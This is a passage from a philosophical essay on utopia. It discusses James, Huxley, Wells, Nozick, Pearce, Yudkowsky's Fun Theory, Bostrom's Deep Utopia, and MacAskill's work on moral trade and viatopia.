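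James later took back this often-quoted reaction. From the train to Buffalo, he saw a workman high up on an iron framework and realised that he had been looking at life as a remote spectator, missing the courage around him on every bridge and freight train. He then saw that hardship alone doesn't make a life significant either. He quotes Walter Wyckoff, who had worked as an unskilled labourer and thought that most of the men beside him led "hard, barren, hopeless lives". James concluded that a life is significant when someone pursues a new ideal with courage and endurance, and he suspected that even the visitors to Chautauqua had struggles he couldn't see.

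On this account a good society must leave people something difficult and worthwhile to do, but it doesn't have to preserve any misery. Hedonium would fail James's test because it has no ideals and makes no effort. A hedonist can reply that James was asking what earns an outsider's admiration. James called inner joy a person's "own private sentimental matter", but to a hedonist it is the only thing that counts.

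The desire for danger can do as much harm as the desire for perfection. Orwell, writing during the Second World War, thought that fascism came partly from a desire to escape a world that was too rational and too comfortable.

Fiction is also a poor guide to how good a place would be to live in, because stories need trouble. Many people would be glad to move to a well-run Swiss suburb, though few novelists would set a thriller there. A reader who finds a utopia dull, like James leaving Chautauqua, knows only that it is dull to look at. The reader's disgust may be a response to something really bad, but we can't tell until we find out what provoked it.

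The narrator of Fyodor Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864) argues that a man drowned in happiness would still do something vile or absurd, just to prove that he was a man and not a piano key. If scientists learned to predict that as well, the man would go mad on purpose. We can share the narrator's wish to be able to refuse without sharing his spite, which makes him a miserable recluse and an unlikely guide to the good life. A society could allow refusal by letting people leave, or live badly if they insisted. A planner could also design people who never wanted to refuse. Whether anything would then be missing depends on whether freedom matters apart from the pleasure it gives.

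Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) describes planners of this sort. The World State produces as many as 96 identical people from one egg, stunts the lower castes before birth, teaches children slogans in their sleep and hands out a pleasant drug called soma. John, who grew up outside it on a reservation, tells one of its rulers that he wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin, and agrees that he is claiming the right to be unhappy. To provide contrast, the state already gives everybody a monthly treatment with all the bodily effects of fear and rage. John must therefore want real danger rather than the sensation of it, much as people who refuse the experience machine want real friends.

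Much of the horror of *Brave New World* comes from the stunted embryos and the slogans, but a hedonist with better technology would need neither. A World State with no castes or brainwashing, whose citizens were just as happy, would still have almost no love, science or serious art. Readers who recoil from that version think that love, knowledge and beauty matter in themselves, which is the first step in Berlin's argument. Their objection no longer depends on tyranny or a lack of contrast.

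They needn't prefer John's alternative either. In a foreword he added in 1946, Huxley said the story's most serious defect was that it offered John only two choices, an insane life in the World State or a primitive one on the reservation. He wrote that if he rewrote the book, he would add a community of people who had left the World State and were trying to live sanely.

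## Utopian thinkers who reject a single finished ideal

Orwell thought the clean, scientific futures of H. G. Wells attracted nobody. Wells (1905) had said much the same about earlier utopias in *A Modern Utopia*. He doubted that anyone had ever wanted to be a citizen of Plato's Republic, or could stand a month of the "relentless publicity of virtue" that Thomas More planned. The people in these books were healthy, happy and beautifully dressed, but they had no personal distinction, and each generation was just like the one before.

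Wells wanted a utopia that was "not static but kinetic", a hopeful stage in a long ascent. He thought nobody could predict which of our certainties the next discovery would overturn. He also thought people want to live with others only for the sake of the individuals they will meet. He rejected a perfectly logical language for his utopia because adopting one would mean assuming that human thought was finished.

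An ascent without a top resembles the EverBetter Wine, except that people at every stage of the ascent already live good lives, whereas the wine's owner gets nothing while waiting. Change alone isn't enough, since societies can also change for the worse. Wells called utopias schemes for improving the interplay of individuals, so he probably counts a stage as higher if it improves that interplay.

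He also thought a modern utopia needs a whole planet, because epidemics and foreign powers would eventually overwhelm anything smaller. A utopia that size leaves people who dislike it with nowhere else to go. A self-selected order called the samurai governs his world state, and the state sets conditions for having children.

### Communities that anyone can leave

Nozick wanted many communities instead of one. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he asked whether any single kind of life could be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra. According to Essential Scholars (2023), he found the idea of one best society for everyone "incredible". The Amish, for example, live without mains electricity, and outsiders who prefer electric light have no reason to stop them as long as the Amish hold nobody captive.

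In *The framework for utopia*, Bader sets out the model behind this. Suppose you can create a world, including its inhabitants, by imagining it. The inhabitants have the same power and can leave for worlds of their own. If you imagine a world where everyone serves you, your servants will leave. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another stable world where they would rather live, so everyone in a stable world regards it as the best available.

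Nozick doesn't let anyone create people who are bound to like the world they are in, since every world could then be stable. Hedonium would break this rule, since its minds would stay only because their designer had given them no ability to imagine anywhere else.

There may be no stable arrangement. Nozick connects his model with what economists call the core, the set of arrangements that no group of members could improve on by leaving together. Suppose three people produce 12 units of welfare together and any two of them could produce 7 on their own. If each gets 4, every pair has 8 and nobody gains by leaving. But if any two could produce 9, no division of the 12 units is stable, because some pair gets 8 or less and would gain by leaving.

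In real life people also stay where they are because moving is expensive or someone stops them. Bader therefore argues that a community's stability shows it is the best one for its members only if they could leave freely and at no cost. He concludes that none of Nozick's arguments for a minimal state as the framework for these communities succeeds. He also points out that variety isn't a goal of the framework. If everyone wanted the same life, a single uniform community would be best. A right to leave also can't settle how many people there should be, since people who don't exist can't choose where to live.

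### Gradients instead of uniform bliss

Someone could try one community after another and be miserable in all of them. As a young man, John Stuart Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if society adopted every reform he wanted, and realised that he wouldn't. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* reports that the philosopher David Pearce thinks Mill was right. Pearce thinks people with our genes would suffer even in the Garden of Eden, so a lasting improvement has to raise the level to which their moods return.

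David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to end suffering in all sentient life. EA Forum's *David Pearce* distinguishes his goal, "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss", from constant maximum bliss. Suppose that burning a hand feels like −8 to someone today, a dull meeting like −1 and a friend's visit like +6. Adding 10 to each gives 2, 9 and 16. The person never suffers but still has a reason to pull the hand away and look forward to the visit. Uniform bliss would put all three at 16, so the person's feelings would no longer guide them.

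In a debate on Pairagraph, Pearce argued that well-designed gradients would preserve critical insight, personal growth, close relationships and almost all of people's existing values. His opponent, the psychologist Brock Bastian, agreed that we should abolish suffering if we could, but highly doubted that we could. Jo Cameron's cheerful life makes abolishing suffering look more possible, but she has burned herself without noticing, which shows that the signals replacing pain would have to be hard to ignore.

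Once machines could protect everyone's hands, a hedonist who accepted the whole programme would have a reason to remove the gradients too, because the three experiences average 9 with gradients and 16 without them. Pearce told the interviewer Ludwig Raal that his aim is "superhuman bliss", but he is a negative utilitarian, so he puts ending suffering first, and suffering would end with or without gradients. To prefer the gradients even when nobody needs their guidance, he would have to think it matters that our feelings respond to what happens to us.

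### Fun Theory

Yudkowsky wrote his essays on Fun Theory partly in reply to Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. One of its characters, Peer, lives as software and has set a program to give him a new passion at random intervals. He has written over 300 comic operas and spent 67 years studying the brain. He now makes table legs, and after finishing 162,329 of them he can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000.

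In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky called this passage utterly horrifying. He said he might carve one table leg if he could learn something from it, but Peer learned nothing from his latest leg that he hadn't learned from the others.

*31 Laws of Fun* (2009) condenses the series into advice for people who imagine utopias. Yudkowsky observes that making a video game easier doesn't always improve it, so a utopia should replace drudgery with difficult and interesting problems. People should keep having experiences that teach them something. Each person's life should also get better over time, in ways they can look forward to but not fully predict.

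People should also make their own plans. Yudkowsky suggests choosing good general rules at the start and then not steering anyone's life towards the best result. This limits optimisation, since a planner who foresaw an unhappy marriage would have to let it go ahead.

Steady improvement is hard to arrange because people get used to good things, as *Continuous Improvement* explains, and each gain may have to be large enough to notice. Yudkowsky calculated, not very seriously, that if the brain's chemical signal for someone's best pleasure had to grow by 10 percent a year, in less than 1,200 years there would be enough of the chemical to collapse into a black hole. A fixed yearly gain is easier to sustain but might become too small to notice. If a life starts at 100 and gains one unit a year, the gain is only 0.1 percent by the time the life is ten times as good.

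Yudkowsky also thinks that a better world should frighten us at first, just as parts of ours would horrify Benjamin Franklin. If so, his horror at Peer's workshop is weak evidence against it, and so is other people's horror at hedonium. One reader of *Complex Novelty* wasn't disturbed by endless orgasms but dreaded an eternity of proving useless theorems.

### Whether novelty runs out

Yudkowsky wrote, "Learning is fun, but it uses up fun." A person who solves a Rubik's Cube discovers ideas that apply to many other puzzles, so a second cube is less exciting and a larger one is not much better. Smarter minds use up puzzles faster, but they can also understand puzzles that were beyond them before, and Yudkowsky expects the supply to grow faster than they can exhaust it.

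He thinks this would work even if the number of worthwhile lessons grew only with the square of a mind's size. Suppose a mind of size 1,000 has a million lessons to learn and learns one a day, so that they last about 2,700 years. Growing to size 1,001 adds 2,001 lessons, enough for another five and a half years, so this mind can avoid running out by growing very slowly. If learning speeds up in proportion to size, each further unit of size still adds about five and a half years of lessons. If learning speeds up faster than that, the lessons added by each unit last less time than those added by the one before.

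No mind can keep growing forever on limited resources. A mind with a fixed memory has a finite number of possible states, so if it lives forever, it must eventually repeat itself. That could take an extremely long time. Even 300 bits of memory allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, although most of those states would be no more interesting than static.

Yudkowsky also pointed to the busy beaver numbers, each of which seems to require new ideas to prove, but he called this evidence inconclusive. Mathematicians had proved the first four when he wrote, and an online collaboration proved the fifth in 2024. Another of his readers worried that if people could copy insights from one brain to another, they might enjoy only those that were new to everyone, and there might not be enough for a whole civilisation.

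Novelty of some kind could probably last as long as the stars, but a person who wants discoveries as important as the first ones could run short of them much sooner.

### When nobody needs your help

Yudkowsky wanted to leave people hard problems to solve. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a "solved world" where machines do everything better than people and human nature has become fully malleable. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom worries less about the end of paid work than about what he calls deep redundancy. Tiny robots could exercise our muscles while we slept, and machines could edit new skills into our brains, so we would have no practical need to train or study.

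Scott Alexander's *Book Review* in Astral Codex Ten orders Bostrom's answers by how strict people are about what counts as cheating. People who don't mind cheating could simply have pleasure. For example, a walk at sunrise might combine the joy of having a first child with Einstein's excitement at glimpsing relativity. Others could use improved minds to appreciate art and scientific truths. If the greatest works stopped being interesting, smaller pleasures might last. The 162,330th cup of tea, on someone's 200th birthday, may be no worse than one a century earlier. The number is almost certainly a deliberate reference to Peer's table legs, of which there are one fewer.

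For people who want to strive, Bostrom suggests "artificial purpose". Someone can climb Everest on foot even if a machine could take them to the summit, just as climbers today choose not to use helicopters. People who want their efforts to matter to others could arrange for one person to be sad unless another reaches the top. A post on Astral Codex Ten calls this a little gimmicky. Bostrom's last suggestion is ritual and remembrance. Nobody can have a robot fast for them, and if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do it.

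Alexander doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict exactly how much each person would ever lift, a weightlifting contest would test only who had missed the fewest training sessions. He prefers Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones without rescue, where climbers could die. But someone would have to decide what to do about a climber who fell into a crevasse and begged for help.

Philosophers disagree about whether such lives would have meaning. In Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life requires producing something of value, which people couldn't do if all human effort were redundant. Bostrom replies that it might be enough to love and appreciate what is good. He also suggests that immense pleasure and beauty could make up for any loss of meaning.

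Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against one another. Suppose a life in the solved world has 100 units of pleasure and 2 of purpose, while a good life today has 10 and 8. The solved world offers the better life only if a unit of purpose is worth less than 15 units of pleasure, and no list of ways to fill the time can show whether it is.

On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson criticises Bostrom for asking what people much like himself would want. Bostrom says little about honour, conquest or having as many descendants as there are stars in the sky, which have mattered a great deal to other cultures. Hanson also expects the inhabitants of any world like the one Bostrom imagines to be far more capable than us and to have different values. He compares Bostrom to people in the Soviet Union who assumed that intelligent aliens would be communists.

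Hanson's point is serious if a life goes well when people get what they want, because Bostrom may be wrong about what they will want. The point matters less if some things are good for people whatever they want. Future creatures might love conquest, but predicting that they will doesn't make it good.

In *Characterising utopia* (2020), on the blog Thinking Complete, Richard Ngo observes that transhumanists usually want to make individuals happier, cleverer and longer-lived, yet most people say that relationships are what make their lives meaningful. He would also want a utopia to end loneliness and let friendships deepen over lives far longer than ours. He admits that wealth doesn't reliably bring this about, since people who need one another less can become more isolated and put their energy into competing for status.

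Relationships may be the best answer to deep redundancy. A woman who wants her oldest friend at her wedding doesn't want a wittier substitute, so no machine can improve on the friend's presence. Hedonists can offer her the same feelings without the friend, but that is the same offer as the experience machine, which many people refused because they didn't want to lose those they loved.

### Dividing the galaxies

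People who disagree about what is best may not have to settle the matter before they act. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would agree even after long reflection with superintelligent advisers. People who walk in different directions from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but can be very far apart after a hundred miles. Similarly, our present moral agreement may not last, because most of us have barely begun to reflect on ethics.

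MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something that matters more to the other side. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob hates litter, Bob can start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved.

The same could happen on a much larger scale. Suppose one group wants a common-sense utopia and another group, the utilitarians, accepts the total view. The common-sense group takes the Milky Way, and the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach. If there are 20 billion other galaxies, the utilitarians give up only one part in 20 billion of what they wanted, and the common-sense group gets nearly everything it cares about. If they split the galaxies evenly instead, the utilitarians would lose half of their ideal future and the common-sense group would gain almost nothing.

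This bargain works because one group's values level off. When neither group's do, both can gain only if some use of resources serves them both well. Imagine that hedonists and lovers of wisdom control equal numbers of galaxies. If each group pursued only its own ideal in its own galaxies, each would get half of what it wanted. A civilisation of blissful, wise people might be 90 percent as good as the ideal on each view, in which case both groups would do better to build it everywhere. If it were only 30 percent as good, they would do better to pursue their ideals separately. Forethought expects such compromises to be poor when each side's ideal is very specific. Hedonium is about as specific as an ideal can be, since any matter that supports wisdom could have supported more pleasure.

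Similar values don't necessarily make trade easier. Two people who worship different gods may have less to trade with each other than with an environmentalist.

Threats could make trade worse than no contact at all. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he hands over his resources. Carrying out even a few threats could do enormous harm. If a unit of resources can produce 100 times as much bad as good, the harm from spending 1 percent of resources on cruelty outweighs the good from the other 99 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this problem important but say they haven't studied it closely.

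Trade also can't help a view that nobody with power holds. Suppose one person in a million has the right values and would act on them. If eight billion people share power, about 8,000 can bargain for those values. If a hundred randomly chosen people hold all the power, the chance that any of them has the right values is about one in 10,000. A majority could also ban what a minority most wanted to do with its share.

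Even so, these arguments made MacAskill more hopeful. He used to think the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 percent of what it could be, and he now puts it at 5 to 10 percent.

A single person who is unsure what matters could divide resources in a similar way. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident in the total view and 10 percent confident in the common-sense view, and gives the best future a score of 1 on each. Setting aside one galaxy for a common-sense utopia then gains about 0.1 in expectation and loses less than a ten-billionth. But if value on the rival view also keeps growing with resources, this person would devote every galaxy to the total view, much as the mayor could spend the whole budget on comfort. Real bargainers avoid this problem because they don't need a common scale. Each side only has to know which offers it would accept.

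### A place to stop on the way

MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) proposes aiming for a society from which people could still reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He calls this society a viatopia and compares it to the higher ground that lost travellers should climb to before they choose a direction. His immediate concern is the arrival of superintelligent AI, which he thinks will force people to make lasting decisions quickly.

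MacAskill wants to avoid utopianism, because past utopian ideals often look dreadful to later generations. He also wants to avoid solving only the most urgent problem, which is close to what Popper recommended. MacAskill argues that this approach gives no way to decide what to do first when many huge problems arrive together. He borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which people want whatever else they want. For a whole society, these might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and to trade. A viatopia should also keep many futures possible and help better arguments to win over time.

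A viatopia would have to rule out some futures to keep others open. For example, it would have to stop a group that could turn every reachable galaxy into hedonium next year. MacAskill wants arrangements that nobody can easily overturn, but the people who design them would have great power over everyone who was still undecided.

Waiting also wastes energy, because stars burn while people deliberate. Bostrom earlier estimated that a utilitarian should accept 10 million years of delay to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point. At that rate, a thousand-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. A maximiser can therefore support a long pause, but not an endless one, because a civilisation that always postponed its decision would never gain the value it was waiting for.

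### What a maximiser would trade away

MacAskill defines viatopia by its chances of leading to a near-best future, so he still aims for the best, though he declines to describe it yet. The other proposals are easier to tell apart if we ask what gains would persuade each proponent to break their own rules.

Suppose a planner could double the total amount of pleasure, knowledge, friendship and discovery in the universe by locking the people of one village inside it. Someone who wanted the largest weighted sum of these goods would do it, even if the sum included the villagers' freedom. That person is still maximising, but over several goods instead of one. Nozick would refuse, because he treats people's rights as limits on what anyone may do to them, not as amounts to add up. If the doubling instead required one person's lifelong agony, Pearce would have reason to refuse, because he puts ending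 suffering first.

It is harder to guess what Yudkowsky's rules require. He says a utopia must meet them all at once, but doesn't say how much novelty would make up for a loss of freedom. If none of the villagers ever tried the gates, a hedonist would think locking them had done no harm.
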